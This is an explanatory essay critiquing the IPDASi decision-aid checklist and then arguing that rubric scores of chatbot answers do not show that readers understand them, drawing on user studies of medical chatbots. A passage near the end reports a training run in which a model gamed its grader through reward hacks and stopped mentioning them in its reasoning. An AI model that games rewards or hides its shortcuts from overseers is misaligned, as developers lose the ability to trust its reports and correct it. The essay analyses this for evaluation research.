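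They also think that IPDASi's items on tests have a major gap, because none requires an aid to say how common the disease is. Suppose that 10 in 1,000 women have breast cancer, and that a mammogram detects 90% of cancers and gives a false positive in 7% of women without cancer. For every 1,000 women screened, it will flag 9 with cancer and about 69 without, so nearly nine in ten positive results are false. A woman who knows only the 90% and the 7% could easily believe that a positive result means she almost certainly has cancer. IPDASi does have an item on the chances of detecting the disease with and without the test, which gives readers some idea of how common it is, but a woman with a positive result needs to know how likely that result is to be false.

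Across the 23 aids, scores on the five items correlated at 0.89 with scores on all 47 and at 0.66 with scores on the certification items. Dowie and colleagues take the first correlation to confirm that the instrument could be much shorter, and the second to confirm that preferences make a major difference.

However, the five items are part of the 47 and none of them is among the certification items, so the first correlation would probably be higher whatever anyone's preferences were. If all items are about equally related, the correlation to expect between *k* items and the total of *n* items that includes them is

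√( k × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) / (n × (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)) )

where ρ is the average correlation between two items. CancerNetwork gives a standard deviation of 23.8 for the totals. If ratings on a typical item have a standard deviation of about 1 point, ρ is about 0.24, and any five typical items should correlate with the total at about 0.81. A similar calculation gives about 0.68 for the correlation between five items and ten different ones. The observed 0.89 and 0.66 are close to these figures, so the correlations do little to show that the five items are an especially good selection or that the two sets reflect different priorities.

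The effects on certification are better evidence that the choice of items matters. Dowie and colleagues applied the official pass mark, at least 3 out of 4 on every item, to their five items, and only three of the 23 aids passed. Two aids, which they call Schonberg and Keevil, changed status:

| Aid | Minimum standards | Five items |
|---|---|---|
| Schonberg | Fails, because it gives no update policy and does not say what happens next if the test finds nothing | Passes |
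| Keevil | Passes | Fails, because it does not describe well enough how the evidence was selected or synthesised |

A health service would offer women a different aid depending on which list it used. The reanalysis includes no trial results, so the service couldn't know from either list which of the two aids would leave women better informed.

### A different index measures a different thing

Dowie and colleagues argue that an index of decision aid quality is a *formative* measure, meaning that its items and weights define what it measures. Temperature, by contrast, exists whether or not anyone measures it, so if two thermometers in the same room disagree, at least one is wrong. A cost-of-living index for pensioners can differ from one for students without either being wrong, because the two groups buy different things. In the same way, the five items and the 47 measure two different things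 under the same name, rather than one underlying quality in less or more detail.

Two indexes can rank individual aids differently even when they correlate closely, as the full IPDASi and its short form do. In Elwyn and colleagues' 2009 table, a website on medicine for high blood pressure scored higher than a booklet on statins on the full instrument (51.8 to 43.9) but lower on the short form (35.5 to 53.6). Both sets of scores come from the same raters' assessments of the same materials. The order changed because the short form drops more than half of the items and counts the rest equally.

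Researchers who report using IPDAS may also mean different lists. *The Implementation of Shared Decision-Making Using Patient Decision Aid Tools* (2025), a review of research on breast cancer treatment, found that almost half of its papers named a specific version, and that those papers used five different versions. The oldest had 80 criteria and the newest had 11 domains.

Dowie and colleagues argue that the choice of items and weights usually reflects the interests of whoever makes it. They count reputation, career and loyalty to a school of thought as interests, and say they have such interests too. They favour aids that calculate how well each option fits a patient's priorities, but this feature earns no credit on IPDASi. They link the omission to clinicians' interest in not having to deal with patients who arrive with a calculated preliminary opinion. They give no evidence of this motive,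 but the omission matters regardless, because aids of this kind did best in Witteman and colleagues' review of values exercises.

They see no justification for judging an aid by how it was developed once researchers have tested its outcomes properly, yet two of the five items on their own list concern field testing and the selection of evidence. These items may be meant for aids whose outcomes nobody has tested yet.

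Dowie and colleagues accept IPDASi as one standard among several. They agree that its long consensus process gives it credibility and that aids should be free to advertise their certification. But they reject calling it a gold standard, or treating an aid as unusable just because it fails the IPDASi standard. They point to measures of health-related quality of life, where several rival instruments coexist and nobody has to pretend that one of them is neutral.

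This argument is convincing about the word "quality", but it doesn't make every comparison between indexes a matter of taste. People who disagree about what makes a good aid can still test which of two total scores better predicts accurate risk perception. They could even use trial results to set the weights, giving more weight to items associated with larger effects. In practice, though, nobody can reliably estimate 47 weights from the 25 trials that the latest Cochrane review pooled for that outcome, and even five would be difficult. Choosing accurate risk perception as the outcome would still be a value judgement, but it would be an explicit one.

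### What equal dimensions reward

Besides the usual IPDASi total, the average of the dimension averages, Elwyn and colleagues calculated a plain average of all items. The usual total reflects the developers' agreement that every dimension should count equally. This prevents a dimension from dominating the total just because it has more items, but it also makes an item more powerful the fewer neighbours it has. A treatment aid has 38 items in nine dimensions, so each dimension is worth 11.1 points out of 100:

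| Dimension | Items | Points at stake on one item, if dimensions count equally | Points at stake on the whole dimension, if items count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 8 | 1.4 | 21.1 |
| Probabilities | 8 | 1.4 | 21.1 |
| Development | 6 | 1.9 | 15.8 |
| Evidence | 5 | 2.2 | 13.2 |
| Values | 4 | 2.8 | 10.5 |
| Decision guidance | 2 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Disclosure | 2 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Evaluation | 2 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
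| Plain language | 1 | 11.1 | 2.6 |

Reporting a readability level can therefore raise the total by 11 points, as much as all eight probability items together. Two otherwise identical booklets on surgery for early breast cancer would get the same IPDASi total if the first presented probabilities perfectly but reported no readability level, and the second reported a readability level but gave no probabilities. If every item counted equally, the first booklet would score 18 points higher.

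In the usual IPDASi total for screening aids, the test items form a tenth dimension and the readability item is worth 10 points out of 100. Hild and colleagues added up the item ratings without weighting them, which makes readability worth only about 2 points out of 100. Their ranking of the 23 mammography aids could therefore differ from a ranking by the usual total, even with identical ratings.

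The readability item also doesn't require that the text be easy to read. Gamble, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Development and acceptability of a patient decision aid*, describe an aid for people considering surgery for degenerative cervical myelopathy, in which wear in the neck damages the spinal cord. Its full text is at grade 11.8, roughly the end of secondary school, and at grade 8.7 when necessary complex words are excluded. The aid met 21 of the 23 quality criteria in version 4, and the two it missed both concerned evidence of effectiveness, so the readability item must have counted as met. Version 5.0 is stricter, and the policy brief by Stacey and colleagues gives a reading level of grade 8 or lower as an example of how to meet the corresponding criterion.

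### Trial results inside the total

A rough calculation shows how large a correlation with trial results the two evaluation items could create by themselves, since they reward evidence that an aid improves knowledge and values-choice congruence. Suppose that nothing else in the score has any connection with trial results. Raters give both items a 4 for the half of the aids with the better results and a 1 for the other half. The two halves then differ by 11.1 points on average, so this part of the total has a standard deviation of about 5.6. The totals of the 30 aids in the 2009 study have a standard deviation of about 12. If effects are normally distributed, being in the better half correlates with the size of the effect at about 0.80, and the total should correlate with it at

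0.80 × 5.6 / 12 ≈ 0.37

With 55 trials, researchers would have an 80% chance of finding this correlation statistically significant. They might then conclude that IPDASi predicts which aids work, when they had found only that aids with good trial results received points for them. If only the knowledge item depends on the trial results, the correlation is about 0.18. It would be smaller if nearly all the aids received credit for that item, as 25 of 30 did in Durand and colleagues' sample.

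Elwyn and colleagues included these items because they expected some developers to say that an aid that met all the other requirements did not need an evaluation, and they thought it was too early in the research to accept that. It is sensible to ask developers for an evaluation. Version 5.0 still lists evidence of effectiveness among its enhancing criteria, and adds one for gathering that evidence with valid and reliable instruments. A clinic may reasonably prefer an aid that has done well in a trial, but it could look up the trial and also learn how large the effect was.

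Hild and colleagues recommended that researchers assess a new aid with IPDASi before publishing it. A new aid usually hasn't been tested in a trial, so it would score low on evaluation regardless of its content.

### The evidence behind the probability items

The probabilities dimension of IPDASi has the best claim to predict what patients learn, but it has also drawn the most detailed criticism. McDonald, Charles and Gafni, in *Assessing the conceptual clarity and evidence base of quality criteria/standards* (2014), found that some of its central concepts were undefined and that the evidence and theory behind it had gaps. The critique began as a McMaster University working paper, *Criteria for Evaluating the Quality of Decision Aids* (2008), in which McDonald checked the references that the IPDAS collaboration's background document gave for each of the 13 probability criteria proposed for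 the original vote.

By her count, those references supported at most one of the 13, the criterion on using a common denominator. The support was indirect, from a study in which people had trouble with scales of the form "1 in X". Another criterion was that aids show both survival and death rates, but the review cited for it had found no clear pattern in how positive and negative wording affected people. The background document didn't mention the criterion on letting patients choose their preferred format. Voters still kept 11 of the 13, about the same proportion as for all criteria. At least for probabilities, McDonald therefore rejects Elwyn and colleagues' statement that the best-supported criteria got the highest ratings.

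The theories cited in the background document did not help much either. Two were expected utility theory, in which people weigh each outcome by its probability, and prospect theory, which psychologists developed because people often don't behave that way. The other two were later theories about the role of feelings in decisions, according to which people may respond more to the possibility of an outcome than to its probability. The theories conflict in places, and none explains why a particular way of displaying probabilities should help patients understand them. If anything, the last two give reason to doubt that precise probabilities will have much effect on a decision.

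McDonald's most important objection is that patients can answer the trials' questions about probabilities correctly by remembering a number. The background document relied on trials in which patients' answers were closer to the scientific evidence after they had used an aid. A woman who correctly answers that mammograms prevent 5 deaths per 1,000 women screened may still not know whether 5 is a lot compared with the harms, or may think that her own chance of benefit must be higher because her aunt had breast cancer. If the measure of accurate risk perception partly tests memory, even a high correlation between it and the probabilities score would not show that aids with better scores improve understanding.

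This critique is strong on the evidence the voters were given, but it assesses only the references in IPDAS's own documents, not everything known about communicating risk. Later reviews found better support for numbers, some kinds of picture and common denominators. The collaboration has also changed some of the items in question. In version 5.0, it dropped the criterion on letting patients choose a format and kept the one on showing both survival and death rates. It now asks developers to use numbers in preference to words and to take care when combining the two.

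Discussion of how much evidence a standard needs continued after the collaboration updated its evidence reviews in 2021. In *Translating Evidence Updates to International Standards*, a commentary in *Medical Decision Making*, Sheridan (2022) asks whether international standards on decision aids need more certainty.

### Meeting the criteria and helping people decide

Hilary Bekker, a researcher in medical decision making at the University of Leeds, raised a broader concern in *The loss of reason in patient decision aid research* (2010), arguing that following the checklist uncritically is "not sufficient" for good decisions. Even if every item is worthwhile, a woman can read a mammography booklet with a table of benefits and harms, a question about what matters most and a worksheet, and still base her choice on her sister's. To prevent that, the booklet's developers would need to know how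 women make this choice and where they go wrong, which they can't learn from a list of features.

Bekker later helped lead the 2021 evidence update, according to Stacey and Volk, and joined the steering committee for version 5.0, so she evidently thought the standards were worth improving.

*Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Treatment Decision Aid* describes a new version of an aid that was almost finished when IPDAS 5.0 came out in March 2025. The developers compared the aid with the new criteria and made a few final edits. It then met all 14 qualifying and essential criteria and 41 of the 46 enhancing ones, and the other five did not apply. The developers also had experts check the result and followed separate principles of user-centred design. But a team that did neither could make similar last-minute edits and get a similar score, so readers cannot tell from the score whether a team took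 these extra steps.

### What a safeguard should be tested for

The argument that the balance items protect against bias also applies to other parts of the standards. Feldman-Stewart and colleagues begin their review of information in decision aids with legal, ethical and psychological arguments for informing patients before they decide about their care. A woman is entitled to know if a maker of mammography machines paid for her booklet, just as she is entitled to know if her surgeon owns the clinic, whether or not this improves her knowledge score.

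The certification criteria are easiest to defend in this way because their purpose is to prevent harmful bias, and that risk remains. In *Appraising the Quality of Patient Decision Aids for Brain and Heart Health*, 24% of the 51 aids did not name their funding source, 20% lacked complete citations and 33% gave no update policy. These omissions are failings even in aids that patients learn a lot from.

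If the checklist is meant as a safeguard, it should be judged by whether it catches bad aids without rejecting too many good ones, not by how well it predicts the size of an average effect. Researchers could return to a set of aids after five years and check whether those with an update policy contain fewer outdated figures than those without. They could also check whether aids that don't name a funder favour a particular product more often than aids that do. Neither study would need patients. The Schonberg aid failed partly because it had no update policy, and results like these would help show whether that was a good reason to withhold a certificate.

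The defence also works much better for the minimum standards than for the total out of 100. An aid that conceals its funder fails under a pass-or-fail rule, but in a total it can make up the lost points on other items. Naming the funder of a treatment aid is worth up to 5.6 points, the same as providing a worksheet or a list of questions for the doctor, so a drug company could leave its name off a booklet, add a worksheet and get the same score.

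## AI answers: scores for the text and effects on the reader

A man who wants to know about PSA testing can now ask a chatbot and get an answer written for him within seconds. Nobody will score that particular answer with IPDASi or test it in a trial. Developers and researchers instead score samples of a model's answers, and it's tempting to read a good score as proof that the model informs people well. The experience with decision aids suggests an argument against that reading:

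1. A checklist scores the text of an answer.
2. Understanding is in the person who reads it.
3. Nobody can know how closely the two go together without measuring both.
4. So a model that passes a balance checklist has not yet been shown to inform anyone.

The conclusion is modest, because such a model may still inform people very well. But the premises need checking, since a chatbot differs from a leaflet in ways that could strengthen or weaken the link between a text's score and its effect on the reader.

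### How well the premises hold

Most published scores for medical chatbots describe only the text of their answers. Owens and Leonard (2025), in *Evaluating an AI Chatbot "Prostate Cancer Info"*, typed 23 common questions about prostate cancer into a custom chatbot. Two raters judged the answers for accuracy and completeness, and an online calculator measured their readability. Sidhu, Selvamogan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information*, had three consultant surgeons rate what four chatbots wrote about six cancer operations. Neither study had patients read the answers and then take a test.

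IPDASi raters usually score the same booklet that a clinic hands out, but chatbot raters may not see the text that patients get. They score answers to their own prompts, and a patient who words the question differently or leaves out his age will get a different answer.

The names of some scores obscure the fact that understanding happens in the reader. In *Appraising the Quality of Patient Decision Aids for Brain and Heart Health*, 45 of the aids averaged 86 out of 100 for "understandability" on a standard rating tool. Raters assign that score by inspecting the material, so it is a prediction of whether readers will understand it.

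Scores for the same text can also move in opposite directions. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (2026), a review of AI in surgical consent, reports that GPT-4 lowered the median reading level of 15 academic medical centres' consent forms from grade 13.9 to grade 8.9. In a Korean study of liver surgery, a language model also made the text easier to read, but reviewers gave the rewritten risk descriptions lower ratings. Only a test of readers could show whether the changes helped them overall. The review reports no gain in comprehension from the studies of rewritten documents.

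A failed item on content is informative even without a trial. If an answer about PSA testing never mentions overdiagnosis, a man who has never heard of it won't learn about it from that answer. A passed item is much less informative without a trial, because he may skip, misread or forget the sentence that mentions overdiagnosis. For decision aids, even the most promising dimension of IPDASi stopped predicting patients' knowledge once Gentles and colleagues took the control event rate into account.

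### Three chatbots and 1,298 users

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025), a randomised study led from Oxford, is the most direct test of whether good AI answers reach the people who ask for them. It first appeared as a preprint, and *Nature Medicine* published it in 2026.

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and asked them to imagine having the symptoms in one or two of ten scenarios. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student at the cinema suddenly gets a very severe headache. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions that led them to that choice. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action, and four others had drawn up the lists of relevant conditions.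 The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, which could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on their own knowledge.

When the models received the full scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one compared with people using the models (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies that a little under half of the control group's answers included a relevant condition. The models alone chose the best course of action in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

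| | Relevant condition named, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned in conversation | Relevant conditions in a user's final answer (95% interval) | Best course of action, model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42 to 0.54 | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39 to 0.50 | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34 to 0.43 | 55.5% |
| Control group | – | – | 0.55 to 0.67 | – |

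On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations. Users scored roughly 60 percentage points lower than the models did alone. About 26 of those points were lost because the model never mentioned a relevant condition, and about 34 because the user didn't pass on one that it had mentioned. A rubric that gave credit for mentioning a relevant condition would have passed about twice as many conversations as the number in which the user ended up naming one.

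Users had trouble telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, hardly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

The earlier loss arose partly because users gave the models incomplete information. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant who mentioned severe stomach pains lasting an hour but left out details of their location and frequency. The model suggested indigestion, but the fuller account pointed to gallstones. The newspaper calls such cases user error, which is a little harsh because patients often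 don't know which symptoms matter, and doctors are trained to ask.

The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly sent for emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room. A rater who sampled only the first conversation would have missed the error.

Listing conditions is arguably an odd test, because someone who has decided to go to hospital may not bother to write down every possible cause the model gave. The course of action matters more to a patient, and the models working alone were less accurate at choosing it than at naming conditions. Users who always followed the advice the models gave when working alone would have been right only about 56% of the time, compared with 43% across the study's participants. The gap is still large for GPT-4o, which scored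 64.7% alone but did not help its users do better than the control group.

### Two substitutes for real users

Bean and colleagues also checked whether the models' scores on exam questions would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions on the relevant conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, and compared the models' accuracy with users' results for each scenario. The two were largely unrelated. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

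The other substitute was a language model playing the patient. In 300 simulated conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten runs got the course of action right or all ten got it wrong.

The researchers tested prediction by regressing people's scores on the simulated scores across the ten scenarios, much as a meta-regression does across trials. A slope of 1 would mean that scenarios 10 points easier for simulated patients were also 10 points easier for people. For the course of action, the slopes were 0.33 ± 0.25 for GPT-4o, 0.31 ± 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 ± 0.38 for Command R+. For naming conditions, they were −0.01 ± 0.34, −0.17 ± 0.29 and −0.01 ± 0.51, in the same order.

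All of these intervals exclude 1, so simulated patients were a poor replacement for people. But with only ten scenarios per model, most of the intervals include both zero and a modest positive slope. Developers therefore can't treat simulated results as users' results, though simulations may still be useful.

The study provides even weaker evidence on whether better-scoring models help people more, because it included only three models. Command R+ was the worst at naming conditions when tested alone, but it mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation, and its users then listed the fewest relevant conditions. These reversals may be due to chance, and ranking models by their effect on users would require testing many more models.

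The scenarios also had right answers, unlike the choice of whether to have a PSA test, and none of the participants was ill. The models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but left open whether their users would benefit. A published replication with 2026 models is hard to find, so the size of the gap today is unknown.

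A chatbot that prompts people for missing details might close part of this gap. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes four studies of this approach, including a randomised, blinded comparison with 130 people. That comparison looked at which chatbot people preferred and how the conversations went, which is useful to know, but people can still misunderstand something after a pleasant conversation.

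### Trials that measured knowledge or decisional conflict

Some trials have measured what patients understood, and one found a clear benefit. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (2026), a systematic review, describes a trial by Aydin and colleagues in people facing coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. One group had the usual consent process with a physician, and the other asked GPT-3 questions about the procedure. The AI group understood the risks significantly better (P < 0.001), but the two groups were about equally satisfied (P = 0.58), so measuring only satisfaction would have missed the benefit.

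This result helps balance Bean and colleagues' findings, especially as it came from a weaker model. But the tasks differed, because Aydin's patients already knew which procedure they would have and could ask about its risks without first describing their symptoms well enough for a diagnosis.

*Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education* (Tundealao, Heidt and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a conversational decision aid. The chatbot, Alex, uses GPT-4 with a restricted set of vetted sources to guide cancer patients through the decision about genetic testing. In a pilot trial with 28 patients, one group used Alex and the other received a letter recommending an appointment with a genetic counsellor. Decisional conflict averaged 33 out of 100 with Alex and 53 with the letter. Knowledge scores were nearly the same, at 4.0 and 3.9 out of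 10.

The trial was too small, as Tundealao and colleagues acknowledge, to show that Alex made patients feel sure without teaching them anything. If knowledge scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the margin of error for the difference would be about 1.5 points. The average decision aid in the 2024 Cochrane review raised knowledge by about 1.2 points on the same scale, so Alex could have had the same effect without the trial detecting it. Alex also offers videos and patient stories and lets people order a test directly, so the trial can't show what the language model contributed.

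A larger trial gives better evidence that decisional conflict can fall without any gain in knowledge. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Web-Based Personalized Machine Learning Recommendations to Enhance Shared Decision-Making*, tested a PSA screening tool on 367 men in Taiwan. The men came to the hospital in 2017 and 2018, and the AI was a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), not a language model. All the men watched a video, talked to trained staff, answered three knowledge questions and rated what mattered to them. Half then saw a screen beginning "Your most likely choice is", followed by either accepting screening or reconsidering it. The model based this prediction on the choices of earlier patients with similar answers.

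The men who saw the prediction had less decisional conflict, by 0.44 standard deviations, and were more satisfied. The screen reassured them but contained no new information about the PSA test, and they had answered the knowledge questions before they saw it. Reassurance may be welcome, but a developer who used decisional conflict to measure how well informed patients were would have counted it as information.

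Lin and colleagues also report that the recommendation strongly influenced what the men chose, but their comparison can't show this. Of the men whom the model expected to accept screening, 50.7% did, compared with 24.2% of the control group, but the model had picked out the men who were most likely to accept anyway. Of all the men who saw a prediction, 55 of 185 (29.7%) accepted, which is 5.5 percentage points more than in the control group (95% interval about −4 to 15). The predictions could still have pushed some men towards screening and others away from it. To find out, the researchers could run the model on the answers they had already collected from the control group, then compare men in the two groups who had the same prediction.

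### How developers score answers

Developers mostly use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a good answer should meet. One is HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for health AI. Physicians wrote its criteria, and a language model judges which of them an answer meets. OpenAI developed its consumer service ChatGPT Health alongside HealthBench and launched the service in January 2026, according to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026).

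Tests of political even-handedness are similar. Anthropic gives a model pairs of requests that approach the same issue from opposite political sides, and a grading model checks whether the two answers are equally helpful and engaged. OpenAI varies the political slant of its questions and has a model grade the answers for signs of bias, such as covering only one side. These tests resemble IPDASi's balance items but improve on them in one respect, by comparing a model's behaviour across users with different views. However, none of the three designs has a person read an answer and explain what it said. An even-handed pair of answers could still leave both readers more convinced of what they already thought.

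If a language model grades the answers, its grading also needs checking. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compared three models with clinicians as judges of whether medical chatbots' answers were complete. As its title indicates, a model and a clinician can reach the same verdict for different reasons. Agreement on total scores would then hide this difference, and the agreement might not last when the answers change.

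*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) revisits the triage test of ChatGPT Health and argues that part of the measured failure comes from the format of the questions. If so, a low score is as hard to interpret as a high one. The study had no human participants, so it could not show which format best reflects what happens with patients.

### When the score becomes a training target

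A score that predicts understanding only weakly can still help a developer choose between answers. Suppose a rubric score correlates at 0.3 with how much readers learn, and a developer keeps the highest-scoring of 100 drafts. If both quantities are normally distributed, that draft will score about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Its readers can be expected to learn

0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75

standard deviations more than readers of an average draft. This is a real gain, though less than a third as large as the gain in the score.

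Training a model on the score is riskier, because the model starts to write answers unlike those used to measure the 0.3. For example, suppose a rubric gives one point for each relevant fact about PSA testing, and readers remember four facts at random from any answer. If an answer has five facts, including overdiagnosis, a reader has an 80% chance of remembering overdiagnosis. If training pushes the answer to 20 facts, the score quadruples, but that chance drops to 20%. Among the original short answers, more facts may well have been associated with better understanding.

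Google has published an example of training pressure making a visible sign less reliable. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for *reward hacks*, ways of getting a high grade without doing the task properly, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words about reward hacks became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacks in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of reward hacks that the model used without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

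If the 26% is the increase in the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while those with some mention fell only from about 89 to 80. Someone who tracked only the wording would have seen a large improvement even though the total number of shortcuts had increased.

This was a small run that did not feed into any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the drop. Other models may behave differently. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

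Training on a balance checklist differs from this case. The model's reasoning was useful to Google as a report on what the model was doing, and the penalty made that report less honest. An answer about PSA testing doesn't report on what its reader understands, so it has nothing comparable to conceal. A model trained on balance items would write answers with more of the features that score well, and some of those features help readers. The likely failure is that all the answers would have matching columns of benefits and harms, whether or not anybody learned more from them. In both cases, though, training acts on the words, and the developer has to measure separately what the model is doing or what the reader understands.

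### The case for rubrics

With a rubric, a developer can score thousands of answers overnight, before anyone relies on them. A rubric can catch answers that leave out overdiagnosis or give only the risks of one option, and it can flag false figures if whoever wrote the criteria checked the evidence. Like the minimum standards for decision aids, a rubric can be worth using just to screen out bad answers.

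Developers can also test whether rubric scores predict what readers learn, much more easily than IPDAS researchers can. A meta-regression of decision aids relies on other people's trials, which have different patients and use different tests. A developer can generate 50 answers to the same question about PSA testing, with a wide range of rubric scores, and randomly assign readers to them. All readers take the same knowledge test, based on the evidence rather than on any of the answers. Random assignment keeps differences in baseline knowledge from biasing the comparison.

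The numbers are manageable. Suppose knowledge scores vary between readers of the same answer with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the true averages for different answers vary with a standard deviation of 5. With 50 readers per answer, the reliability of each answer's average is

5² / (5² + 20² / 50) ≈ 0.76

If the rubric's reliability is 0.80 and its true correlation with understanding is 0.50, the observed correlation should be about 0.50 × √(0.80 × 0.76) ≈ 0.39. With 50 answers, the study would have an 80% chance of finding a correlation of that size statistically significant, so it needs 2,500 readers. Bean and colleagues paid their participants £2.25 each and finished collecting data in under eight weeks. At that rate, 2,500 readers would cost about £5,600, which is a small amount for a company that trains frontier models.

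Such a study would cover only how people respond to a finished answer. It would miss cases in which users leave out a symptom or ask a question that misleads the model. To study those, a developer has to let people hold whole conversations with the model, as Bean and colleagues did. The study would also have to be repeated periodically with answers from newly trained models, because training on a rubric can weaken the correlation that justified using it.
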